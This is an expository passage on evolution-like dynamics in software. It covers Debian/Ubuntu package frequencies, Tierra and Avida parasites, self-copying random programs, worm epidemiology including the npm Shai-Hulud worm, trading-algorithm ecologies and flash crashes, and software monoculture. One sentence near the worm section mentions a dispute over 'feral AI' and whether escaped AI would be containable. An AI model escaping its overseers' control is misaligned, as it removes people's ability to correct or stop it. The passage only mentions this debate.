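The closest numerical match is between bacterial genes and Linux packages. In *Universal distribution of component frequencies in biological and technological systems*, Pang and Maslov (2013) counted how many of 529 bacterial genomes contained each of about 44,000 gene families. They also counted how many of about two million computers running Ubuntu, a descendant of Debian, had each of 192,392 packages installed.

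The two distributions were almost the same. The number of components with frequency $f$ fell roughly as $f^{-1.5}$, or about 32-fold for each tenfold increase in frequency. It then rose to a second peak for components that nearly every genome or computer had, which made the distributions U-shaped.

Pang and Maslov's explanation relies on dependencies. Suppose packages join a collection one at a time, and each new one depends on $D$ existing packages picked at random. Take one package, and let $K$ be the number of packages that need it, directly or indirectly, counting the package itself. When the collection has $n$ packages, each pick has a chance $K/n$ of landing on one of these $K$. As long as $K$ is much smaller than $n$, a new package therefore joins them with a probability of about $DK/n$, and

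$$\frac{dK}{dn} = \frac{DK}{n}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad K = \left(\frac{N}{t}\right)^{D}$$

for the package that was number $t$ to join a collection that now has $N$. If $D = 2$ and the collection has 10,000 packages, about 100 packages need the one that joined 1,000th, and about four need the one that joined 5,000th.

Under this formula, $K$ is larger than $k$ for every package that joined before number $Nk^{-1/D}$, so a share $k^{-1/D}$ of all packages have more than $k$ dependents. The share with exactly $k$ then falls as $k^{-(1+1/D)}$, or $k^{-1.5}$ when $D = 2$. $K$ cannot exceed $N$, and roughly the first $N^{1-1/D}$ packages reach that limit and form the peak. With $D = 2$, about 100 packages out of 10,000 are needed by nearly all the others.

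The measured values of $D$ were close to 2, at 1.7 for the enzymes that Pang and Maslov studied and 2.4 for Linux packages after they removed redundant links. If people choose packages at random and the installer adds whatever those packages need, a package's frequency will be proportional to its $K$. The measured rank correlation between frequency and $K$ was positive, as this model predicts, but only 0.47 for packages and 0.30 for enzymes.

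R&D World's *Researchers find surprising similarities between genetic, computer codes* (2013) covered the study and said that Darwin's theory also applies to technological systems. Pang and Maslov partly encouraged this reading. They preferred an explanation based on function to one based on random growth, and argued that evolution quickly corrects the frequency of any gene that is more popular than its importance justifies.

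But no package in their model works better than any other. New packages pick their dependencies at random, and the most widespread packages are the oldest. The model supports the claim that being needed makes a package common, but it doesn't show that packages become needed because they are good.

Gene and package frequencies also arise differently. Bacteria inherit most of their genes from a parent cell and acquire some from other bacteria. A computer instead has packages because its owner chose them, other software depends on them, or they came with the system. Debian (2011) reported a developer's warning about comparing installation counts, since many machines have some packages by default. These default packages probably account for part of the peak of nearly universal packages.

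Villegas and colleagues compared Debian with a different kind of biological network, in which a link means that one gene controls the activity of another. They used data from yeast and four species of bacteria. In these networks, as in Debian, a few hubs affect many other genes or packages, while the number of influences on any one of them varies much less. Both are also modular, with $Q$ between 0.55 and 0.8 for the gene networks.

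Debian and gene networks differ in how much they reuse their parts. In the gene networks, more than 85% of genes control no other gene. Similarly, about 80% of packages in the first Debian releases had no other package depending on them, but this share fell as developers built new packages on top of existing ones. Villegas and colleagues conclude that Debian grew by reusing packages within modules, while the gene networks may have grown by adding redundant genes at the bottom of the hierarchy.

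They suggest that the similarities come from common adaptive pathways, but their own discussion contains a simpler possible explanation, at least for the hubs. In the bacterium *E. coli* and in yeast, most of the growth came from duplicating genes that other genes control. If a duplicate keeps the original's controllers, those controllers would gain links and grow as hubs whether or not they were useful, just as popular files gain links when programmers copy include lines.

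Changes in Debian, unlike those in a gene network, can be compared with records of people's decisions. Several trends in Debian changed direction around the eighth release, in 2005. Villegas and colleagues could not trace this to a single event, but that release brought a new installer and support for 64-bit computers. Ubuntu also appeared at about that time, and many developers began to maintain packages for both systems.

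### Why a matching pattern is weak evidence

A pattern supports selection only if it is more likely with selection than without it. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{selection} \mid \text{pattern})}{P(\text{no selection} \mid \text{pattern})} = \frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{selection})}{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{no selection})} \times \frac{P(\text{selection})}{P(\text{no selection})}$$

If both kinds of process nearly always produce the pattern, the first fraction on the right is about 1, and observing the pattern should not change anyone's mind, however closely the curves for genes and packages match.

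The U-shaped distribution of gene frequencies can arise without selection. *A neutral theory of genome evolution and the frequency distribution of genes* (Haegeman and Weitz, 2012) reproduces it with a model in which organisms reproduce and die at random, their genomes gain and lose genes, and no gene is better than another. Many nearly universal genes are probably common because they are essential, but the U shape alone doesn't show this.

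Even LEGO sets share some of these patterns. *Component systems* (Mazzolini, Corigliano and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test that works for genomes, texts, software and LEGO. For LEGO, the test pools the bricks from every set, then fills each box at random with as many bricks as the real set contains. The random boxes come close to the real ones in how the variety of bricks increases with set size and in how many sets share a given brick. The test takes the overall frequency of each brick as given, so it doesn't explain why some bricks are common. But it does show that once some components are much more common than others, several other "laws" follow almost automatically.

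Mazzolini and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting what random sampling predicts and studying what is left. In bacteria, for instance, the number of genes of a given type, such as those that regulate other genes, grows with genome size at a rate that depends on the type. Random sampling can't reproduce this, and most other systems made of components don't show it. The details of a distribution can also be informative, even when neutral models produce the right general shape. Mazzolini and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Lobkovsky, Wolf and Koonin that used gene frequencies to reject a neutral model.

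### Extinction and family resemblance

Two of the Linux findings are more informative about evolution than the matching curves, because they come from the history of particular lineages. One is that packages and distributions die out. Debian (2025) announced that version 13 contained over 14,100 new packages and that over 8,840 old ones had been removed. Debian's release notes put the removals at 12% of the packages in the previous version, which came out about two years earlier. If every package had a 12% chance of removal at each release, regardless of its age, about half would be gone after five or six releases.

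Fortuna told Dambrot that the records could show whether a package's risk of extinction is independent of its age, a question the biologist Leigh Van Valen asked about species in the 1970s. If old packages turned out to be safer, it could be because weaker packages disappear early or because old packages have more dependents, which makes them harder to remove. Researchers would also have to exclude renamed packages. Debian puts version numbers in the names of many libraries, so an ordinary upgrade can look like one extinction and one birth.

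The other finding is that related distributions resemble each other. This is evidence of inheritance, because the resemblance would be absent if developers chose packages without regard to what the parent distribution contained. But random copying would also produce it, and so would developers who maintain packages for both parent and child.

Extinction is evidence that distributions survive at different rates, and family resemblance is evidence of heredity. These are two of Lewontin's conditions for selection, which also requires inherited traits to affect survival or spread. Keil and colleagues came closest to testing this by comparing the number of packages in a distribution with its popularity. The number of packages explained about 7% of the variation in page visits and had no significant relationship with the number of registered computers. This is a crude test, since users can add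 packages whenever they like, and a distribution's popularity is not the same as the number of new distributions that descend from it. A better test would use the family trees and package lists to check whether distributions with a given package were more likely to survive or leave descendants than close relatives without it.

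## Parasites, worms and competing trading algorithms

Linux distributions compete mainly through their users' choices. Other programs affect one another more directly, by running each other's code, copying themselves from machine to machine or trading against each other. How well such a program spreads depends on the programs around it, so nobody can judge its fitness from its code alone. The simplest examples come from artificial worlds in which programs copy themselves and nobody chooses which ones survive.

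### How parasites arose in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, created one such world, Tierra, inside a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. He started it with a single program of 80 instructions that does nothing except copy itself:

1. It searches memory for the markers at its own beginning and end, and works out its size from their addresses.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that size.
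3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It releases the copy as a separate program with its own share of processor time, and returns to step 2.

When about 375 copies fill 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper begins deleting programs from the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, and programs that make errors move forward. Variation comes mostly from copying mistakes. The simulator flips a bit about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one copy in 12 to 31 contains a mistake.

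Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One kind arises when a single flipped bit turns the marker for a program's copying routine into the marker for the program's end. The program then calculates its size as 45 instructions, and its offspring lack the copying routine.

Such offspring could not reproduce on their own. But Tierra lets programs run one another's code, though not overwrite it. When the short program searches for a copying routine, it finds one in a neighbor's memory. The parasite does not harm its host directly, but it competes with the host and has only 45 instructions to copy. Selection here is frequency-dependent, because a parasite with no hosts nearby leaves no copies. In a soup containing only the parasite and the original program, the two settled into a stable cycle.

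Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Hyper-parasites evolved later. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control, and it replaces the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's. The parasite then uses its processor time to copy the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. The hyper-parasites' descendants included programs that could copy themselves only in groups, and later cheats that exploited those groups.

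Ray did not design any of this. The parasite in Tierra relies on its host the way a software package relies on a dependency, except that the host gains nothing.

### What Avida needed to evolve something complex

Parasitism in Tierra began when programs lost code. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) examined how programs gain complex abilities, using a similar world called Avida. Each population had 3,600 places, and each new program replaced either its parent or the program in a neighboring place. The first programs could only copy themselves.

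Programs in Avida received extra processor time for performing any of nine logical functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's only logical instruction is "nand", which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. Computing EQU takes at least five nand operations. The easiest functions doubled a program's speed, while EQU multiplied it by 32.

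| What the researchers rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine functions | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested an average of 21.5 million variants each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned a reward. They earned nothing for the simpler functions from which the other populations built EQU, so selection did not favor keeping those functions. The other populations reached EQU by very different routes, and no particular simpler function was necessary.

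In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps. Eighteen of those steps made the program worse than its parent, and two of them cut its fitness by more than half. One of those two came immediately before EQU and disabled a simpler function. When the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared, so rejecting every harmful change would have blocked this route.

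The result helps explain why Grosjean's imagined cluster of computers would not evolve a web browser. If the only test is whether the finished browser works, the cluster resembles the populations rewarded only for EQU. Developers can do better by testing and keeping useful parts. The Avida researchers did something similar when they decided which functions to reward, so Avida is closer to breeding than Tierra is, even though nobody chose the individual programs that reproduced. Some of the selection pressure can come from other programs instead of from researchers. A later Avida study, *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, attributes complex traits to populations evolving in response to each other.

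### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both begin with a hand-written program that copies itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues began with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. They repeatedly joined random pairs end to end, ran each pair as one program, and separated the halves. The language lets a running program overwrite itself and its partner. Within 16,000 rounds, programs that copied themselves had taken over in about 40% of runs, though nothing in the setup rewarded copying.

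They concluded that these programs arose mostly because the strings modified themselves and each other, since takeovers were about as common without random mutation. Two years later, an overlapping team revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a tool that detects a self-copying program as soon as it appears, before it has spread. They used it to compare the original method with simply generating random strings:

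| Method | Average number of programs tested before one copied itself |
|---|---|
| Running random pairs together | 5,000,000 |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, half the bytes valid instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one other useful value counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

The last two methods benefit from people's knowledge of the language, so blind chance would not do as well. Still, they show that interaction isn't an especially good way to find a self-copying program. Interaction is necessary for the next stage, because a program that cannot write to other strings will never take over the population. But when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added one working self-copier to a random population, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time. While it was rare, its partners could easily destroy it, and half the time the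 partner ran first.

No self-copier appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of runs, though one written by hand spread readily in the same environment. The shortest one the team could write took up 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language, both much longer than the first self-copiers in the other languages. This length may explain why none appeared, but the team has no general theory of which languages let self-copiers arise on their own.

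Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, counts a system as alive only if it builds and maintains itself, pursues its own goals and keeps adapting in new ways. She finds that no virtual system yet does all three.

### What ordinary software lacks

Ordinary packages and worms each have some of Tierra's conditions:

| Condition | Tierra | Ordinary package | Worm |
|---|---|---|---|
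| Copies itself | Yes | No, people and installers copy it | Yes |
| Copies contain random mistakes | Often | Almost never | Almost never |
| Copies compete for room | Yes, for memory | Yes, for users | Seldom |
| What removes copies | The reaper | Users and maintainers | Users and security software |

Ray thought real machine code could not support much evolution, because nearly any mutation would break a program. So he gave Tierra only 32 instructions and had programs find code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses. The mutation experiments by Schulte and colleagues suggest that he was too pessimistic, although flipping single bits might do more damage than their edits did.

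The bigger obstacle is that computers rarely make copying mistakes. Ray wrote that computer viruses and worms copy themselves but do not evolve, and Lenski and colleagues added that viruses need direct intervention to mutate. Ray used a simulated computer partly for safety, because programs that evolved in real machine code might escape and be hard to eradicate as they changed. Tierra's programs are only data to the machine that runs the simulation.

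### When a worm can spread

A worm that never changes can still be studied as a population. Let $R_0$ be the average number of machines that one infected machine infects before someone cleans it, when no other machine has protection. If people protect a random share $g$ of machines, the same share of the worm's attempts fail. Each infection then leads to $R_0(1-g)$ more, and the outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1:

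$$R_0(1-g) < 1 \qquad \text{so} \qquad g > 1 - \frac{1}{R_0}$$

If each infected machine would infect three others when none are protected, stopping an outbreak requires protecting more than two thirds of machines. With 70% protected, each infection leads to 0.9 more on average, and an outbreak that starts on one machine reaches an average of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ machines. But with only 60% protected, each infection leads to 1.2 more, and the outbreak can keep growing.

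This calculation assumes all machines have about the same number of contacts. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, worked out what happens when a few are hubs. They define the spreading rate $\lambda$ as the rate of infection along one link divided by the rate at which people clean machines. If every machine has about $\langle k\rangle$ links, then $R_0 = \lambda\langle k\rangle$.

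Hubs raise $R_0$ because they are both easier to infect and better at infecting others. Suppose one machine has 200 links and another has 2. A randomly chosen link is 100 times as likely to lead to the first machine, which can then pass the worm along 100 times as many links. Averaging over the machines that links lead to gives

$$R_0 = \lambda\,\frac{\langle k^2\rangle}{\langle k\rangle}$$

where $\langle k^2\rangle$ is the average of the squared number of links. Here are two networks of 1,000 machines with the same average number of links and a spreading rate of 0.5:

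| | All machines have about 4 links | 990 machines have 2 links and 10 have 200 |
|---|---|---|
| $R_0$ | 2 | 51 |
| Share that needs protection, if chosen at random | 50% | 98% |

In the second network, protecting just the ten hubs, 1% of the machines, does more than protecting a random 97%. About half of the ordinary machines' links lead to hubs, and protecting the hubs stops the worm from spreading through those links. If the remaining links connect machines at random, $R_0$ falls to about 0.75 and the worm dies out.

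In some heavy-tailed networks, the threshold can vanish. If the share of machines with $k$ links falls as $k^{-3}$, or somewhat more slowly, larger hubs keep appearing as the network grows. The average number of links levels off, but the average of its square keeps rising, so even a very small $\lambda$ eventually gives an $R_0$ above 1. This was the main result of the researchers' earlier letter, *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*. The threshold reaches zero only in an infinite network. In a real one, the limited size of the largest hub keeps it above zero, but it may still be very low. If the share falls as $k^{-2.5}$ and few machines have more than 100 to 1,000 links, the threshold is about a tenth of that in a uniform network with the same average number of links.

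Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani tested the idea against records of real computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Many strains died out within two months, but the survivors lasted much longer, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for boot-sector and macro viruses, even though antivirus software usually became available within days or weeks. Surviving viruses typically infected no more than about one computer in 1,000. In a uniform network, a virus that persists at such a low level must have a spreading rate almost exactly at the threshold, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were true of every surviving virus. In a network with hubs, viruses can survive for a long time at low levels over a wide range of spreading rates.

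In simulations of one computer network, protecting the best-connected 16% of machines stopped the infection, while random protection worked only if it covered nearly all of them.

*Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, 2004) argues that many important networks lack a few highly connected hubs that could be protected to stop a virus. Inside a company, for example, nearly every computer can contact every other. Stopping an epidemic would require protecting the best-connected 10% of users in a network of email address books, and 87% in a network of actual email traffic. A virus's author can also change which network the virus uses, so a defense that depends on the shape of one network may not last.

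They proposed throttling instead, which limits how many new connections a computer can make in a given time. The Nimda worm of 2001 tried to connect to about 400 new machines per second, while normal use involved about one new web server per second or fewer. A limit of one per second would barely affect ordinary users but would slow Nimda by a factor of 400, so spread that took a day would take more than a year. Throttling lowers $R_0$ only by giving people time to clean an infected machine before it infects many others. It works less well if only some computers use it, or if a worm's traffic looks normal.

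### The npm worm

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through the npm registry. It passed from infected packages to developers who installed them, and from those developers to any packages they maintained. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on September 16. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, put the number at over 500.

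We cannot calculate $R_0$ from these figures, partly because they come from different counts and partly because they count packages. The relevant population for the threshold is probably maintainers, since the worm cannot spread from a developer who maintains no packages but can spread widely from one who maintains hundreds. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* describes a wave in May 2026 in which a single account published 639 malicious versions in an hour. Counting packages makes this look like explosive growth, even though only one maintainer was known to be infected.

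Protecting maintainers is also promising. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites work by Zimmermann and colleagues showing that a small set of maintainers accounts for much of npm's risk. If so, the registry resembles the network with ten hubs more than the uniform one, and strong protection for a few accounts should help everyone.

The worm, or something like it, kept returning:

| Date | Reported scale | Relation to earlier versions |
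|---|---|---|
| November and December 2025 | Not given | Updated functions |
| February 2026 | 19 packages | Descendant or copycat |
| May 2026 | 639 malicious versions in one wave | New version, with source code soon public |
| August 2026 | Over 400 or over 1,300 packages | Described as a variant |
| September 2026 | 4 packages | Identical to a copy from May |

Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes the waves of late 2025 and the new version of May 2026. The two August figures both describe a worm called ChainDrop and come from reports published on the same day. Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) gave the lower number, and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave the higher one. The two billion installs measure the packages' popularity, not the number of infected machines.

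### Does malware evolve, or do its authors redesign it?

The copy of the worm that turned up in four packages in September 2026, after a gap of 111 days, had not mutated. Its checksum matched that of the May version exactly. By then npm had begun to hold new releases for five to 15 minutes and scan them for malware, but the scanner missed a file that security companies had identified months earlier. The worm's return and its passing the scan are therefore not evidence that it had adapted.

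If every copy within a wave is identical, selection has no variation to act on. The changes came between waves, and where their source is known, people made them. Akamai reports that a group called TeamPCP claimed authorship of the new version of May 2026. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani had written that older viruses also changed over time, "driven of course by their programmers' skills". In the Price equation, such changes belong to the second term.

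Selection may still act among versions. Security teams remove some sooner than others, and authors presumably build on versions that worked. The older virus records fit this, since boot-sector and macro viruses lasted about 14 months and viruses that infect program files only six to nine. But the difference could come from how well users protected themselves against each type, and longer survival doesn't show which viruses later authors copied. By the time of the study, worms that spread by email had become the dominant type. Email may have given them an advantage over viruses that traveled on floppy disks, or authors may have seen an opportunity and written for it. Probably both happened, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

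To measure them, researchers would need to know which version each new one came from, and that is often unclear. The February 2026 worm used the same *Dune* theme as Shai-Hulud, but Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) quotes researchers who could not say whether it was "a direct descendant or a copycat". A shared theme is weak evidence of descent, because anyone can imitate it. Tracing descent has probably become harder since May, when the source code became public and other authors could copy and edit it.

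Worms reproduce like organisms, but most of their known changes come from programmers redesigning them. In the dispute over feral AI, some people see the fact that worms have been containable for decades as a reason to expect that escaped AI would be too.

### Trading strategies as species

Trading algorithms don't usually copy themselves, but each one's success depends on what the others do. In *Market force, ecology and evolution*, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer compares a trading strategy to a species and the money invested in it to the size of the species' population. He draws a food web of who profits from whom, in which successful speculators make money from people who need the market for other purposes.

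Suppose a share reliably rises by 2% every Friday, and a fund writes a program to buy on Thursday and sell on Friday. Its buying raises Thursday's price, so each million dollars invested might cut the gain by 0.1 percentage points. The gain would then be 1.9% with one million dollars in the strategy and zero with 20 million. The strategy does best when it is rare, unlike an old programming language, which is protected by conformity. As the strategy spreads, it tends to destroy the pattern it exploits. In Farmer's account, strategies or the web connecting them must become more complex to exploit whatever patterns remain.

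Farmer later modeled this process with Maarten Scholl and Anisoara Calinescu in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2020). In their model, value investors buy shares that look cheap, trend followers buy shares that have been rising, and noise traders buy and sell without good information about a share's value. The return on each strategy depends strongly on how much money is invested in each of the three. Without chance, the market would slowly approach a state in which all three strategies earn the same return. With realistic amounts of chance, it spends long periods away from that state, and shifts of wealth among the strategies help to predict when prices will be wrong or unstable.

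At the balanced state, the three strategies help one another, since more money in one raises the returns of the others. The relationship between trading strategies can change with the amounts of money involved, so "predator" and "prey" are not fixed labels.

The model is deliberately simple, and there are few studies of real market ecologies because most researchers can't see who made each trade. Scholl and his colleagues compare this to watching one animal eat another without knowing either one's species.

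Chance also makes selection among strategies slow. Suppose a strategy earns an average of 5 percentage points a year more than its rivals, and this advantage typically fluctuates by 10 points from year to year. After $T$ years, the uncertainty in its average advantage is $10/\sqrt{T}$ points, so the advantage is twice the uncertainty only when $T$ reaches 16 years. Investors who move their money after one good year are therefore often rewarding luck, and the strategy's designers will probably have rewritten it long before 16 years have passed. Success also increases the money a program manages rather than the number of copies of its code.

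### Flash crashes

Interactions among strategies can also go wrong much faster than investors can move their money. In a simplified version of Farmer's market, an order changes the price by an amount equal to its size divided by the market's liquidity $L$. Suppose programs with total capital $W$ respond to a price change $r_t$ by placing orders worth $aWr_t$, where $a$ measures how strongly they react. The next price change is then

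$$r_{t+1} = G\,r_t, \qquad \text{where} \qquad G = \frac{aW}{L}$$

$G$ works like a worm's $R_0$. If it is below 1, a disturbance fades, and if it is above 1, each price fall triggers a larger one. If two funds run programs that each contribute 0.6 to $G$, either program is harmless alone, but together they bring $G$ to 1.2. A regulator who tested each program separately would approve both. $G$ also depends on liquidity, and doubles if half the other traders withdraw.

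US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes on May 6, 2010. A joint report by two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traced the start to one program selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts. The program targeted a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth, which raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands, so it overstated the demand from buyers.

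Smaller and faster events are more common. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson et al., 2013) counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and early 2011, or about 14 per trading day. Each lasted less than 1.5 seconds, moved the price by more than 0.8% and included at least ten consecutive changes in the same direction. The paper suggests that many algorithms with similar strategies were acting at once, too fast for people to intervene.

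The number of these events alone doesn't show that crowds of algorithms cause them. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) attributed such events to a type of large order that sweeps through several exchanges at once, and to the rules that allowed it. A single order of this kind can move a price many times in one direction without a crowd of algorithms. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would need to know who placed the orders, but most lack this information.

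### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far. It acts on the interaction between programs, so it can work without anyone knowing which program is at fault. In the 2010 crash, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover. The pause interrupted the chain of price changes and gave buyers time to return, which raised $L$ in the equation.

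Balthrop and colleagues recommended rate limits for the same reason, and noted that the idea applies to any cascade that moves faster than people can respond. US stock exchanges, for example, now pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they close until the next day.

Regulators could also watch for danger before prices move. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* points out that regulators potentially have access to every participant's balance sheet, which would let them track how much money each strategy has. Circuit breakers don't need this data, but they react only after prices have started to fall.

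A circuit breaker can also change what traders do. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. They said traders had hurried to sell as prices neared the limit because they feared they couldn't sell afterward.

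## Shared code and the risk of failing together

Trading programs cause a flash crash by reacting to one another. Programs can also fail together without interacting if they share code. A population so uniform that one flaw affects most of its members is called a monoculture, a term borrowed from farming.

A monoculture can form without anyone planning it, because most of the choices that lead to one are sensible. A developer who needs to handle dates saves work by installing the package that thousands of projects already use, and gets code that many people have tested. Companies choose a common operating system because it runs the programs they need and plenty of people know how to maintain it. Each choice makes the next person more likely to choose the same thing. A flaw in a popular library then affects every program that depends on it, and dividing a system into modules, as in Debian,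 doesn't help if all the modules use that library.

Suppose ten systems each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. How often they fail together depends on what causes the failures:

| | Independent causes | A tenth of each system's failures come from a shared flaw | All failures come from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number failing per day | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
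| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 1% |

Testing the systems one at a time would show them to be equally reliable in all three cases. But all ten almost never fail at once when the causes are independent, while with a fully shared flaw they do so one day in a hundred. Even a little sharing makes simultaneous failure far more common, as the middle column shows. Uniformity also has an advantage, since days with at least one failure are about a tenth as common as they are with independent causes.

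### One faulty file

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed customers' Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The outage halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. That percentage understates the disruption because many of those machines belonged to organizations that other people rely on.

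CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), an alert from the same day, lists the faulty file's timestamp as 04:09 UTC and its replacement's as 05:27. Computers that came online after 05:27 were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux machines.

CrowdStrike withdrew the bad file after 78 minutes and sent out the repair through the same channel, as a newer version of that file. This protected computers that had not yet received the bad file. But many of the crashed ones needed a workaround that staff had to apply by hand on each machine unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of Windows sensors (the copies of Falcon on customers' machines) were online again by July 24 and about 99% by July 29. The number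 normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery took about ten days.

CrowdStrike sent this flaw directly to customers' machines in an update, so it didn't have to spread from one machine to another like a worm or outcompete another version. Customers can protect themselves by pausing such updates, but a paused sensor becomes less effective over time, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*. A compromise is to release updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1% of these machines and waited for reports, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging temporarily adds diversity because the old and new versions are in use at the same time.

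### The argument of 2003

The best-known case against software monoculture is *CyberInsecurity*, a report by seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). It criticized Microsoft, whose Windows system made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. Geer and colleagues pointed out that worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because the next computer they reached was likely to be the same kind as the last.

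Geer and colleagues' central distinction is between redundancy and diversification. A backup generator is redundant, and it protects a hospital if the first generator breaks down at random. A second computer with the same vulnerability as the first does not protect against an attack that can reach both. To guard against such attacks, they recommended diversification, as farmers do when they plant more than one crop. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry.

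A trade association that had supported the antitrust case against Microsoft published the report, though it said the conclusions were the specialists' own. Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report came out. Three years later, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), he felt vindicated when Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would include code-scrambling. Code-scrambling adds diversity with little effort by making copies of a program differ in ways that matter to an attacker but not to the user.

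One objection to diversity is that it makes computers harder to manage. In a mailing-list message, *Re: CyberInsecurity* (2003), Florian Weimer replied that companies would do better to put enough resources into protecting a uniform set of computers, since most companies were taking no countermeasures. He added that diversity requires a workforce that can handle it. Geer and colleagues' own figures support him. An organization with two operating systems has two sets of patches to install, and Geer and colleagues counted a mandatory patch about every six days from Microsoft alone and doubted that many users could keep up.

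Diversity also gives attackers more distinct flaws to exploit. This helps an attacker who needs to break into only one of the ten systems in the table, but identical systems are easier to shut down all at once. A bank may therefore want diversity if it fears a total shutdown, but may not if it fears the theft of a file stored on every system.

A 50% cap would not necessarily stop a worm either. If each infected machine would spread the worm to three others, more than two thirds of machines must be immune to stop it. The cap would limit the damage to half the machines if the worm could not also attack the other system. Geer and colleagues noted that the Nimda worm could already use any of five vulnerabilities.

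### Do separately written programs fail separately?

All of this assumes that different programs have different flaws. Engineers relied on that assumption in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately. A computer then runs every version and takes a majority vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, the majority fails on about three inputs in a million.

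Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

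Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can change the result when numbers are rounded. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred at both universities, so copying between classmates is unlikely to explain them.

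A model by Eckhardt and Lee shows that programmers need not copy at all for this to happen. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability $\theta^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathrm{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathrm{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Two versions fail together as rarely as independence predicts only if every input is equally difficult. Any variance in difficulty makes joint failures more common. Suppose versions fail on 1% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two versions fail together on 0.01% of them. But if 2% of inputs are hard, each version independently fails on half of those, and neither fails on the rest, the two fail together on 0.5% of all inputs, 50 times as often.

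Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. They also warned that their result came from a single short program. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence where the required reliability is extremely high. For example, if two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs, checking that they fail together only once in ten billion, as independence would predict, would take tens of billions of runs.

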